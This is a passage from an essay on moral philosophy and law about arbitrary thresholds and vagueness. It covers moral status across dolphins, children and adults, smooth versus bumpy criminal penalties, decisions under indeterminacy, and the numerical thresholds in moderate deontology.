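Shelly Kagan's proposal that any degree of autonomy gives a being some standing resembles Corabi's distinction between no mortal sins and one.

Floris and Timmer reply that even minimal autonomy must begin at some point. Autonomy depends on abilities such as remembering information and choosing between preferences, which also come in degrees. We have no principled account of how developed these abilities must be for a creature to be autonomous at all.

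How much it matters exactly where autonomy begins depends on how much moral status a trace of it gives a creature. Floris and Timmer describe three possibilities. Status may rise steadily with autonomy, rise and gradually flatten out, or be the same for all autonomous beings. A small error in placing the starting point matters a great deal if every autonomous being has full status, but hardly at all if status rises steadily from zero, because a creature at the starting point then has almost none. Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself one goal every ten years, such as having lunch now. If all autonomous beings have the same status, this creature would be our equal.

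Kagan prefers status to rise with autonomy, so he avoids making the lunch-eater our equal. But people differ in autonomy too, and if rights strengthen with autonomy, some humans have weaker rights than others. Kagan eventually defends a few distinct levels of status because they are more practical. Floris and Timmer point out that those levels need thresholds, although someone who draws thresholds for practical reasons can defend them as we defend a speed limit.

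### A smaller jump

Floris and Timmer keep thresholds but make less depend on them. They call this the moderate discontinuity view, and it combines two claims:

- Beings close to the threshold, but on opposite sides of it, differ only moderately in moral status.
- If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, this is because one or both are far from the threshold.

Floris and Timmer use an example with a scale for the property that gives beings moral status and a threshold at 5. On the rival view, which allows a large jump at the threshold, a being at level 4 has a moral status of 4 and a being at level 6 has a status of 10. If status measures how much a being's interests count, the second being's interests count two and a half times as much as the first's. But the threshold could just as well have been at 4, which would have given both beings the higher status. Floris and Timmer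 think such an uncertain line can't support such a large difference.

They then suppose that the being at level 4 is a dolphin, the being at level 6 is a three-year-old child and an adult is at level 10. Their most controversial conclusion follows in three steps:

1. The dolphin and the child are close to the threshold, so the child's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's.
2. All persons are equal, so the adult's status is the same as the child's.
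3. So the adult's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's.

Someone who wants the adult's status to be far above the dolphin's has to give up one of the first two steps. The table compares the large jump with three versions of the moderate view. The dolphin's and the child's statuses in the first row come from Floris and Timmer, and the other figures are invented to fit their descriptions. Below the threshold, status always equals the level of the property.

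| View | Dolphin (level 4) | Child (level 6) | Adult (level 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump at 5, then equality | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Jump of 2 at 5, then equality | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Jump of 1 at 5, then a steady rise | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| No jump, but equality from 5 upwards | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The adult ranks far above the dolphin only in the first and third rows. The first row has a large jump between them, and the third also ranks the adult above the child. Floris and Timmer find inequality among persons unacceptable, so they reject the idea that persons are greatly superior to animals. In their view, small medical improvements or entertainment for humans couldn't justify harming dolphins or apes, and protecting these animals' habitats could matter more than expanding farming or tourism.

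Christiano (2014) describes a similar choice in a draft paper about rationality and equality. One option is to accept that differences in rational capacity bring some differences in moral status, while people remain equal in another respect. The other is to treat differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which don't affect people's status but may call for some redistribution. The second option keeps persons equal but leaves open how large the jump at the threshold may be.

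### Do vague zones have sharp edges?

Floris and Timmer's weakest claim is that a vague zone must either have sharp edges or spread over the whole scale. A mountain has no sharp edge, but it doesn't cover the whole country. Inferring that a zone has no limits because it has no sharp edge commits the line-drawing fallacy again. If there is higher-order vagueness, it can be unclear whether a dolphin is a borderline person, even though a mouse is clearly below the zone and an adult human is clearly above it.

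So a defender of the standard response can consistently say that moral status has a vague boundary and that the boundary of the vague zone is vague too. This is a good answer to the question of what status various beings have, but it doesn't settle how to treat them. Even if their status is vague, the decision about treatment is as sharp as Sider's division between heaven and hell. A laboratory either kills an animal or lets it live. If the law gives borderline beings the benefit of the doubt, somebody has to decide which beings are borderline, and some animal will narrowly fail to qualify.

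Higher-order vagueness therefore protects the theory from one of Floris and Timmer's criticisms but not the other, because a great deal still depends on an arbitrary decision. Treatment that changes gradually, as some legal penalties do, would reduce the problem, but that isn't possible when the outcome is death.

### Is a moderate jump less arbitrary?

Floris and Timmer admit that shrinking the jump doesn't give us a better reason to put it at 5. They claim that an arbitrary line should carry less weight, which is reasonable, because a mistake about its position then does less harm.

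But it is unclear why any jump should remain. With the large jump, a being at level 4.9 has a status of 4.9 and one at level 5 has a status of 10, a difference of 5.1. A jump of 2 reduces the difference to 2.1, and a jump of 1 reduces it to 1.1. Anywhere else below the threshold, the same step in level changes status by only 0.1, so even the smallest of these jumps makes one step count eleven times as much as the others. Of the four views in the table, only the one without a jump fully respects the proportionality principle.

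It is also unclear how large a moderate jump may be. Floris and Timmer suggest that counting one being's interests twice as much as another's would be a weak form of priority. They treat the difference between statuses of 10 and 4 as a strong one, though the first is only two and a half times the second. Their figures are just illustrations, and "moderate" can be useful without a sharp boundary. But they can't say exactly how large a difference in treatment an arbitrary line may justify, so their remedy has a vague limit too.

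The view without a jump still needs a point where differences in capacity stop mattering, and that point can be just as arbitrary as the location of a jump. Suppose we move it from 5 to 8. The dolphin's status stays at 4, but the child's becomes 6 and the adult's becomes 8. The adult now counts twice as much as the dolphin, and the child is no longer the adult's equal. Status doesn't jump at level 8, but choosing 8 instead of 5 greatly changes how the three compare.

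### Do dolphins have to be close to children?

The conflict Floris and Timmer describe also depends on some animals, such as their dolphin, being close in level to some persons. If the cleverest animals were at level 1, a theory with a jump of 2 could give every person a status of 7 and every animal a status of 1 or less. Persons would then be equal to one another and far above animals in status, and both of Floris and Timmer's claims about thresholds would hold.

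Dougherty and Poston's idea of a gap is more useful here than it first seemed, since there could be a large gap between species. But it can't settle the matter, because some human beings would occupy the levels in between. A baby would have to pass through those levels on the way to becoming a person, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities would remain at them. Someone who relied on the gap could still hold that persons are superior to animals, but not that all human beings are equal.

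Defenders of human equality may reject the scale and say that what matters is a rational nature, which the baby shares with the adult and the dolphin lacks. McMahan examines a version of this view in which every human being is internally directed towards becoming rational. He points out that a human being could lack some of the genes needed to build a brain capable of reason. It is hard to see in what sense such a human being would be directed towards rationality.

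He adds that being directed towards rationality is itself a matter of degree. Most babies need only food, shelter and care to become rational. We can imagine another baby who also needs a simple medicine, a third who needs an operation, and so on, each needing slightly more outside help than the last. Near the far end is a child who needs new genes, and beyond that child is a kitten that could become rational with a sufficiently powerful gene therapy. If only beings with their own potential for reason are our equals, somebody has to decide how much outside help a being can need before that potential no longer counts as its own.

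## How should cases near a line be treated?

People have to decide how to treat beings even when they don't know whether those beings are our equals. They might vary treatment as gradually as the beings themselves vary, so that nobody gains or loses much by falling just on one side of a line. Or they might treat any being that could be our equal as if it were.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

The American law professor Adam Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a law smooth if a gradual change in what people do brings a gradual change in the legal result. A dimmer switch is smooth in this sense, while a bumpy law is more like an ordinary light switch, which does nothing for most of its movement and then turns the light on all at once. In Arkansas, for example, someone who sells illegal drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten years on top of the usual sentence. The extra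 term is the same whether the sale took place 100 or 900 feet from the school, but a dealer 1,001 feet away gets no extra years.

Kolber also compares two kinds of speeding fine, using a hypothetical limit of 30 miles an hour. Every speeding driver pays $100 under a fixed fine, while under a rising fine a driver pays $10 for each mile an hour above the limit.

| Speed (miles an hour) | Fixed fine | Rising fine |
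|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0 | $0 |
| 31 | $100 | $10 |
| 40 | $100 | $100 |
| 60 | $100 | $300 |

Both fines have a line at 30, but going from 30 to 31 costs a driver $100 under the fixed fine and only $10 under the rising one. The fixed fine also gives someone already driving at 40 no financial reason to avoid speeding up to 60.

In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021), he adds that a badly placed line does less harm when the law is smooth. Suppose the limit should have been 32, and that the police stop one driver at each whole speed from 31 to 40. The fixed fine wrongly takes $100 from each of the drivers at 31 and 32, and treats the other eight correctly. The rising fine overcharges the driver at 31 by $10 and the other nine by $20 each. The total overcharges are:

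- Fixed fine: 2 × $100 = $200
- Rising fine: $10 + 9 × $20 = $190

The rising fine hardly reduces the total error, but it spreads the error over more people, so that nobody loses more than $20. This is an improvement if the problem with an arbitrary line is how much it can cost one person.

In many American states, a driver who recklessly kills a pedestrian is guilty of manslaughter if the recklessness was ordinary and of murder if it was extreme. Jurors have to draw that line, usually without knowing what sentence will follow. Kolber compares them to someone who must say which of 100 women in a row are "tall" without knowing whether the women need to reach a high shelf or play professional basketball.

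Making a law more precise doesn't make it smooth. A ban on driving above 60 miles an hour is precise and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is vague, but either could carry a fixed fine or one that rises with the driver's speed. Kolber accepts that bumpy laws may be cheaper to apply, give people clearer notice and leave officials less discretion. Even so, he thinks criminal law is bumpier than it needs to be.

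### Should the law be gradual because morality is?

Kolber's main reason is that the leading theories of punishment are smooth. If people deserve punishment in proportion to their guilt, slightly more guilt deserves slightly more punishment. If the aim is to prevent crime, slightly more dangerous offenders usually call for slightly longer sentences. The legal philosopher Re'em Segev, in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, restates the reasoning like this:

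1. Morality is usually continuous: a gradual change in one morally important factor brings a gradual change in another.
2. The law should usually track morality.
3. So the law should often be continuous.

The argument is valid if we read "usually" and "often" sensibly. For example, if "usually" means 80 per cent of the time, "often" can mean 64 per cent, which is 80 per cent of 80 per cent.

Segev questions step 1 because most people think an act is either permissible or wrong, however small the difference that makes it so. Standard consequentialism says that we must always do whatever has the best results. Suppose it would be best for a rich woman to give $1,000 a month to people in need, very slightly less good to give $990, and very bad to give nothing. On the standard theory, giving $990 is wrong, and so is giving nothing. Segev compares this to failing a student who scored 98 per cent.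 He prefers scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without dividing them into right and wrong. So he accepts step 1 for acts, but warns that the step depends on a radical and unpopular theory.

Kolber may not need a theory that radical. Someone can believe that giving $990 is wrong, but only trivially so. Segev himself notes that the standard theory can rank wrong acts by how bad they are. Punishment could then start near zero and rise with the seriousness of the wrong, as the rising fine does, even though a driver is either over the limit or not.

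Luck is harder to fit into a smooth theory. Kolber imagines two drunk drivers who swerve home along the same route. One arrives without hurting anyone, but the other hits and kills a skateboarder. If actual harm affects how much punishment people deserve, the two drivers deserve very different sentences even though they behaved equally badly. Kolber answers that harm is another smooth scale, because the second driver would have deserved less punishment for hitting a dog and less still for hitting a street sign. Segev replies that this still leaves a big difference in blame between drivers who are otherwise almost identical.

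Segev doubts step 2 because we don't know enough to say how gradual the law should be. Kolber calls the gap between a bumpy sentence and the ideal one "rounding error", but Segev objects that there is no error if the reasons for a bumpy law are stronger than those for a gradual one. Those reasons are moral too. A simple law may prevent more crimes, or save money that the state can use to protect people elsewhere, and victims deserve their suffering even less than a slightly over-punished offender does. How gradual the law should be depends on the effects of a great many possible laws, so Segev thinks the current law is as likely to be too gradual as not gradual enough.

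This is a fair warning about the law as a whole, but cases are easier to assess under some laws than others. Once the police have measured a driver's speed, working out a fine that rises with it takes almost no extra work. A graded law of self-defence would be much harder to apply, because courts would have to measure how unreasonable each defendant had been.

### Cases that cannot be ranked

That kind of measurement may be impossible for many legal concepts. In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni (2021) argue that gradual treatment requires us to put the doubtful cases in order. We can't give someone 60 per cent of a penalty for being 60 per cent of the way to an offence without a scale that measures that distance, and Katz and Sandroni think there usually isn't one.

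They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who was discussing a British law that lets the police shut down raves. A rave needs a crowd, so he compared three groups:

- Group A is 1,000 people scattered around Hyde Park.
- Group B is six angry people shouting outside a government building.
- Group C is the same as group B with one more person.

Suppose A is 1,000 people spread across a park, B is a handful of protesters standing close together, and both are borderline crowds. If they were crowds to exactly the same degree, adding one more person shouting to B would make it more of a crowd than A. But one extra person doesn't seem enough to do that. So A and B aren't equal, and we have no better reason to rank either above the other. Both the number of people and how closely they stand together matter, and we have no way to tell how much of one makes up for a lack of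 the other.

Katz and Sandroni find the same problem in the law of negligence. We might rank careless acts by how much harm they risk, or by how far that harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose one driver risks a harm of 100 for a benefit of 90, and another risks a harm of 30 for a benefit of 5. The first driver is worse if we compare the harms, but the second is worse if we subtract the benefits, which leaves 10 for the first and 25 for the second.

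Katz and Sandroni think this is why courts give one side a complete victory, even where the two sides would have compromised. In *Bush v. Canfield* (1818), to use their simplified figures, a buyer paid $5,000 towards $10,000 of flour. The flour's value then fell to $7,000, but the seller never delivered it. The buyer wanted the $5,000 back. The seller offered $2,000, because the buyer would have lost $3,000 if the sale had gone ahead. If they had settled, they would almost certainly have split the disputed $3,000, but the court gave the buyer all of it. Katz and Sandroni say we don't see the halfway figure as the right answer, even when we can't tell which side is right.

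Their argument doesn't rule out gradual laws where one scale is enough, as with speeding. Even with crowds, a law could punish the organisers of C slightly more than those of B without comparing either with A. A strict line also has trouble with cases that we can't rank. If a court counts A as a crowd but not B, it treats them completely differently even though it can't say that A is more of a crowd. Similar penalties for both would be easier to defend.

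Katz and Sandroni's most contested example is the development of an egg into a newborn baby. They deny the seemingly obvious ranking in which each stage is at least as valuable as the one before. Two newborns are more valuable than one, but they claim that two unfertilised or just-fertilised eggs are worse than one, because somebody would have to throw the eggs away if they stayed at that stage. On their view, eggs therefore have negative value, and an earlier stage may be worth more than a later one.

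This claim is hard to accept. A couple having fertility treatment would usually rather have two embryos than one, because an embryo can develop further. Opponents of abortion would also deny that a fertilised egg is waste. And even if value fell below zero before it rose, we could still rank the stages, just as we can rank a business's years by profit when it lost money in the first two. The example gives gradualists about personhood little reason to worry, though they still have to explain how growing abilities combine into a single degree of moral status.

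### Choices with nothing in between

Ranking the cases isn't always enough, because some choices don't come in degrees. David Friedman, in *Mapping Problems*, thinks many difficulties in law and moral philosophy come from trying to match a continuous scale to a yes-or-no response. Abortion is one of his examples, since a doctor can't partly kill a fetus, whereas a fine can be $10 or $300.

A law can still make the requirements and penalties around the choice gradual. It could require stronger reasons for an abortion with each month of pregnancy, and give a doctor who broke the rules at 25 weeks a lighter punishment than one who broke them at 35. This would be fairer to doctors near a line, but it would do much less for the woman and the fetus, since the abortion would either happen or not. Giving a being an intermediate moral status has the same limit, because it changes how strong a reason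 we need to kill the being but not what the being loses if we do.

The vote is also hard to divide. A country can give young people different rights at different ages, but a 17-year-old either gets a ballot paper or doesn't. The state could count that ballot as half a vote, but that would create second-class voters, and a vote is valuable largely because it counts as much as anyone else's.

### Playing safe

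If we have to choose between yes and no, we can at least guard against the worse mistake. A hunter who can't tell whether the shape behind a bush is a deer or a person shouldn't shoot, even if it is probably a deer.

Expected value makes this advice more exact by multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. Suppose that wrongly killing a person counts as a loss of 100, that killing a being that isn't a person counts as no loss, and that refraining costs 10 either way. If *p* is the probability that the being is a person, killing it has an expected loss of 100*p*. We should refrain whenever

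100*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.1.

If killing a person is a loss of 100 and refraining is a loss of 10, we should refrain when the probability of personhood is more than 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, killing has an expected loss of 30, three times the loss from refraining, even though the being probably isn't a person.

The result depends heavily on the size of the losses. If refraining means a loss of 60 instead of 10, we should refrain only when the probability is above 60 per cent. The same doubt about an embryo might therefore rule out a trivial experiment but not one that could save many lives. That doubt is also a weaker reason against abortion when continuing the pregnancy would be a heavy burden. If refraining means a loss of 10, someone who counts killing a person as a loss of 1,000 would refrain at any probability above 1 per cent. People who agree that we should be cautious may therefore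 still disagree about almost every actual case.

The rule also draws a line, at 10 per cent, but a small mistake about where it falls does little expected harm. If the probability is 11 per cent, killing has an expected loss of 11 and refraining has a loss of 10, so wrongly choosing to kill is worse by only 1. Kolber claims a similar advantage for smooth laws. The actual harm can still be large, because a being that turns out to be a person loses everything if we kill it.

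### What if there is no hidden fact?

The shape the hunter sees is either a deer or a person, and a better view would settle which. A borderline case of personhood may be different, because even if we knew everything about a fetus's brain and body, there might be no answer to whether it was a person.

J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the contrast with an example about a promise. Suppose you talked to Mary at a party about voting for her as party president. You now prefer her rival, Fred, but you would owe Mary your vote if you had promised it. If you can't remember what you said, you are uncertain in the ordinary way, and a witness could help. But suppose you remember every word, your words were ambiguous, and you were on the borderline of being too drunk to make a promise. A witness could then tell you nothing more. If you know that there is no fact about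 whether you promised, it seems odd to wonder about it or look for evidence, and just as odd to say that there is a 30 per cent chance that you did.

Epistemicists can keep the probabilities, because they believe there is a sharp boundary that we can't find. Endicott rejects such boundaries in *The Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, part of his thesis. He accepts that we can't know some facts, such as whether the Earl of Orkney crossed the Atlantic in 1398. But he thinks that the meaning of a word guides speakers in using it, and that a guide nobody could ever know about makes no sense. An epistemicist can reply that a rule may guide us well in clear cases even if we can't know its boundary.

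Some choices seem to stay hard even when one option improves slightly, which is another reason to doubt that every hard choice involves ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you can give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, and can't say which would do more good. If the expected values were exactly equal, an extra penny for one charity would settle the choice. Yet the choice seems just as hard with the extra penny, much as adding one protester to one of two groups doesn't settle which is more of a crowd. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams treats choices between conflicting values as cases where it is indeterminate what we should do.

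Even if there is a fact about who is a person, it may be the wrong kind of fact for this calculation. We can be unsure about the fetus, such as whether it can feel pain, or about morality, such as whether feeling pain is enough for full moral status. Williams thinks only the first kind of uncertainty should affect what we ought to do, so on his view someone who knew all about the fetus and doubted only the moral principle couldn't use that doubt in an expected-value calculation. This is controversial, because a person with such a doubt still has to act and may want to avoid the risk of doing something terrible.

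### Choosing without probabilities

To see what is missing when we have no probabilities, Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses an imaginary machine called the Cabinet, which he takes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in and a man called Omega comes out. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers him an investment that will cost him a last party but make Omega rich. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams gives the outcomes these values for him:

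| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet gives Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, investing has an expected value of 0 and refusing has one of −40, so he should invest. If the machine instead changes him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, the values in the table can stay the same, but there is no longer an obvious way to weigh the two columns. Alpha also cannot do something halfway between investing and refusing.

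The numbers match those in the example about killing. Investing is better by 90 if Omega is Alpha and worse by 10 if he isn't. Refraining from killing is better by 90 if the being is a person, since we lose 10 instead of 100, and worse by 10 if it isn't. With ordinary probabilities, investing is the better choice if the chance that Omega is Alpha is above 10 per cent, and refraining is the better choice if the chance that the being is a person is above 10 per cent. If it is indeterminate whether the being is a person, we still know how much is at stake either way, but we can't say whether we are above or below 10 per cent.

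Some theories of vagueness supply a substitute for the missing probability. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines a bowerbird that wants as many blue objects as possible and can have either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. If an object counts only when it is true that it is blue, and it is neither true nor false that a borderline object is blue, the bird should take the clearly blue one. If truth comes in degrees and each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the two count as 1.2 and the bird should take the pair. If each is blue to degree 0.4, they count as 0.8 and the bird should take the clearly blue one.

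We can apply the same reasoning to a borderline person. If killing a person is a loss of 100, killing a being that is a person to degree 0.3 is a loss of 30. A degree theorist who refrains when the loss exceeds 10 would therefore spare it, as would someone with the same threshold who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is a person. But if it is neither true nor false that the being is a person, and a death counts only when it is true that a person died, killing it counts as no loss. A stricter rule would forbid killing unless it was definitely true that the being was *not* a person. Williams mentions this way of extending moral caution from risk to indeterminacy. The rule would protect every borderline person, but it needs its own justification, because someone who kills a borderline person is not taking a risk about an unknown fact.

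Williams himself thinks that when it is indeterminate what we ought to do, we have to make up our minds, and his approach doesn't use probabilities or degrees. Someone who decides to vote for Mary judges that such conversations count as promises, and resolves to treat similar ones the same way. A doctor who decided that a borderline fetus was a person couldn't decide the opposite about an identical fetus a week later. Making such a decision is rather like adopting a convention, except that one person can do it alone.

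On this view, we may choose any option that isn't definitely wrong. Williams's reason is that nobody could blame us for the choice without taking a side on a question that has no definite answer. A critic who says the doctor should have decided the other way is only making another judgement call.

Williams thinks we shouldn't make such decisions lightly. The doctor could just as easily have reached the opposite judgement and done what she now considers wrong, so her way of deciding is unreliable even if her decision isn't wrong. Williams therefore thinks a moral person will choose a definitely permissible option when there is one. For example, a scientist who could learn just as much from a skin cell shouldn't destroy a borderline person, and we don't need to know a probability to see this.

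But unlike expected value, Williams's preference for the definitely permissible option takes no account of how burdensome that option is. If a pregnant woman may definitely continue her pregnancy, and it is indeterminate whether she may end it, his account suggests that a moral person would continue, however much she would suffer. It wouldn't imply that she must, since ending the pregnancy isn't definitely wrong either.

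Lawmakers may not have a safe option. Allowing abortions of borderline persons might wrong the fetuses, and banning them might wrong the women. If it is indeterminate which of these laws is permissible, a legislature can only make a judgement call. Unlike Alpha or the doctor, it makes that call for many people who would have decided the other way.

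## Do moral theories fail if they need a numerical threshold?

Legislators who have to make a judgement call may not find the answer in a moral theory, because some widely held theories contain lines that can be as hard to defend as a voting age. One theory must specify how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing an innocent person, and another must specify what standard of living counts as enough.

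Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone condemns this, even though four more people would survive.

Absolutists think that no number of lives could justify killing an innocent person. That is hard to accept if the alternative is the destruction of a city, so many philosophers prefer moderate deontology, also called threshold deontology. On this view, killing an innocent person to save a few others is wrong, but killing one becomes permissible, and perhaps required, once enough is at stake. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of stakes that are high enough.

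### From one hostage to 400

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, asks where the change happens. Suppose terrorists will kill a hostage unless you murder somebody else. Ellis calls this murder Act 1. In Act 2 you murder one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400, in which you murder one person to save 400 people on a hijacked plane. A moderate deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not. Ellis argues that this leads to four claims that can't all be true:

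1. At some number of lives saved, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

One could reject claim 2 by saying that a wise person would weigh the murder against the deaths and judge how many deaths are enough. Ellis dismisses this as bluff because nobody has explained how to do the weighing. One could also say that there is a correct number, perhaps 27, which we can't discover. Ellis finds this even stranger than a hidden moment at which a fetus becomes a person. We can at least imagine an unknown fact about the fetus, such as the day God gives it a soul. But it is hard to imagine what else we could learn about 27 deaths that would explain why they are enough and 26 are not.

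He thinks the problem arises because a moderate deontologist has to compare the wrongness of an act with the deaths it would prevent. When a driver breaks the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital, we can compare the risk of speeding with the risk of delay, because both are risks of death or injury. But deontologists think murder is wrong for reasons other than its results, so they can't measure its wrongness in deaths.

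This shows that moderate deontologists have no formula, but they may be able to compare the two without one. Nobody has a formula for weighing a beautiful house against a long commute, yet a slightly prettier house is clearly not worth four extra hours of commuting a day. Ellis admits that we may be more certain of the middle ground between absolutism and consequentialism than of either theory.

### Just above and just below the line

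Alexander (2000) raises a different problem in *Deontology at the Threshold*, which would remain even if we knew the threshold. He supposes that torturing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives. Cook (2017) discusses three of Alexander's cases in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a master's thesis defending the view.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages, each beside a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 hostages are now in danger, so it seems the police must stop. The terrorist could therefore protect his mother by giving up one hostage, and still keep the other 99.

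Cook replies that the police may continue, because the torture as a whole will save 100 people. But he also accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty rescues, the torture would have been wrong from the start. So the police might not know whether they were acting permissibly until the torture was over. If a new officer takes over when one hostage remains, she can save only one life by torturing the mother further, and stopping wouldn't undo the earlier rescues. It is hard to see why those rescues should allow her to continue.

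In another case there are only 99 hostages, all near a single bomb. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the explosion, though it may injure him. The police trick him into moving closer, which raises the number of lives at stake to 100, and then torture the mother and save everyone. Cook says tricking the man was wrong because the police used him to make the torture permissible, but accepts that the torture did become permissible. Alexander adds that the man might have agreed to help if the police had asked. Yet both think that moderate deontologists should not let people create a justification for torture by volunteering to be in danger. The torture would therefore be permissible if the police deceived the man but not if he agreed to the plan.

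Alexander's third case again has 100 hostages, but the police torture both the terrorist's innocent brother and sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. Torturing either sibling alone would have been permissible. Alexander asks whether the police violated the rights of both or only one, and if only one, which. This case seems the easiest to answer. If two people overload a lift that could have carried either of them, neither one is the person who overloaded it. The police needed a stronger justification for a plan to torture two people, and without it they wronged both.

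### Would a vague threshold help?

Moderate deontologists most often reply that the threshold is vague. On this view, some of Ellis's acts are clearly wrong and some are clearly permissible, but no act is the last wrong one. This weakens two of Alexander's cases, since one hostage more or less would no longer clearly change what the police may do. But if 1,000 people were held hostage and the police freed them one at a time, the number still in danger would eventually be clearly too small to justify torture.

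Ellis accepts for the sake of argument that wrongness comes in degrees, and suggests cases between his numbered acts, such as murdering one person to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he argues that a vague range is as arbitrary as a point. The claim that the change happens somewhere between 50 and 60 needs as much defence as the claim that it happens at 57, since someone else might say between 7 and 20. Agreement among people settles roughly where red turns into orange, but Ellis thinks it can't settle a moral question, because anyone must be able to ask whether their whole community is mistaken.

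This is a good answer to anyone who thinks vagueness solves the whole problem. A speed limit has a defensible range because it has a purpose, and calling the moral threshold vague doesn't give it one. Still, moderate deontologists can start with a very wide range if we are sure that Act 1 is wrong and that murdering one person to save a million is not.

The size of the change at the threshold also matters. Robert Nozick said that he had imagined a sudden transition. If murder were a terrible wrong when it saved 49 lives and perfectly acceptable when it saved 50, one life would make an enormous difference. But suppose the reason against killing one person is as strong as the reason to save fifty. Then the case against killing is stronger by 40 lives when we could save ten people, but by only one life when we could save 49, and the case for killing is stronger by one life when we could save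 51. A small mistake about the threshold then matters much less, though we still have no explanation of why the number is fifty.

### Can common moral judgements locate the threshold?

Cook proposes to find the threshold by asking people. He thinks it is a range in which we may kill but don't have to. For example, killing might be forbidden if it would save fewer than 50 people, optional from 50 to 100, and required above that. The range would begin where people, on average, became unsure what was right, and end where they became sure that killing was right. Different cultures might have different thresholds.

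Ellis had already objected that even if everybody agreed on a threshold of 50, this would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" unless someone could say why. Alexander likewise wanted a deeper explanation, even if almost everyone chose 56. Cook replies that moderate deontology only aims to organise common moral judgements, so it doesn't have to explain them. That may be enough for describing what a community believes, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to kill and wonders whether the community is right.

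Cook also treats doubt as a sign that either choice is permissible. But a juror who can't decide whether a defendant is guilty doesn't think both verdicts are correct.

Even the averaging requires an arbitrary choice. Suppose five people become unsure at 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 lives. The mean is

(10 + 20 + 50 + 100 + 1,000) ÷ 5 = 236,

but the median, the middle answer, is 50. Nothing in common sense says which to use, and the choice would decide whether we may kill one person to save 100. Cook would also leave out absolutists and strict consequentialists, on the grounds that their judgements conflict with common sense.

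A moderate deontologist must also decide which harms count towards the threshold. The philosopher Samantha Brennan argued that we may not seriously harm one person unless at least one of those we help has as much to lose. Cook asks us to imagine cutting off one person's arm to save the thumbs of a million others. On Brennan's view, this is wrong however many thumbs we would save. But if cutting off the arm would also save another person's arm, the million thumbs do count, provided a thumb is important enough to count at all.

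Brennan's rule has some appeal, because none of the million would suffer anything as bad as losing an arm. A stronger view, that harms to different people don't add up at all, would imply that five deaths are no worse than one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Do rival theories avoid arbitrary numbers?

Defenders of moderate deontology can reply that other theories need unexplained numbers too. A consequentialist who wants to minimise suffering has to say how many mild headaches are as bad as a broken leg. Ellis himself doubts that every measurement consequentialism requires makes sense. An absolutist who forbids killing no matter how many lives it would save still has to say how great a risk of death an act may carry, since even driving to the shops might kill someone.

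Consequentialists can say that their exchange rate is at least between things of the same kind, because headaches and broken legs both reduce well-being. But knowing this doesn't much help someone work out how many headaches equal a broken leg. The comparison with rival theories shows that if an unexplained number is enough to refute a theory, very few theories avoid refutation, though it doesn't justify a threshold of fifty lives or any other number.

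One way to explain a threshold is to derive it from the purpose of a moral rule. The British philosopher Brad Hooker thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that would do the most good if nearly everyone in each new generation learned to follow it. The burden of teaching the code counts against it. Hooker thinks the best code would forbid lying, stealing and killing, but let us break these rules to prevent a disaster. That raises the question of how bad something must be to count as a disaster.

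Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses an example from Leonard Kahn. A demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the number is 7,999,999. Kahn supposes that if we keep subtracting one person, the harm will eventually be too small to count as a disaster. He denies that this makes "disaster" vague. On his definition, something is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would do more good than not letting them. Letting them either would do more good or it wouldn't, so Kahn's view seems to imply an exact boundary. He says the boundary wouldn't be arbitrary, because the theory gives the reason for it.

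Woollard thinks that a year of torture for even one Londoner would justify an ordinary lie, so she suggests changing the example so that John would have to cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying. What counts as a disaster depends on which rule we would have to break.

Woollard's main objection is that people have to learn the code. They would have to see a huge moral difference between, say, 40 victims and 39, but no such difference between 39 and 38. She compares this to teaching people that pain matters differently on Tuesdays. Telling them that the best code includes this rule would only make them ask why. An exact speed limit is worth learning because drivers need it every day, but very few people need a rule for bargaining with demons. Woollard concludes that the best code would leave the boundary vague. In hard cases, we might expect people to feel some regret about their choice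 without blaming them for it.

This is a convincing reply to Kahn, though Woollard worries that it may be circular. Hooker's theory is supposed to determine which moral judgements are correct, so we can't choose a code by first judging that some of its distinctions are morally arbitrary. Woollard suggests relying instead on the psychological claim that an incoherent code is harder to learn.

Hooker's approach also offers a way to find the range. We could compare the harm people would do by misusing a loose rule with the harm a strict rule would fail to prevent. Ellis's own solution is similar. He suggests modeling moral requirements on the law, where a rule's purpose gives us a range within which we can pick a point. But to accept this, deontologists would have to give up the idea that murder is wrong in itself, whatever purpose the rule against it serves.

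### How much is enough?

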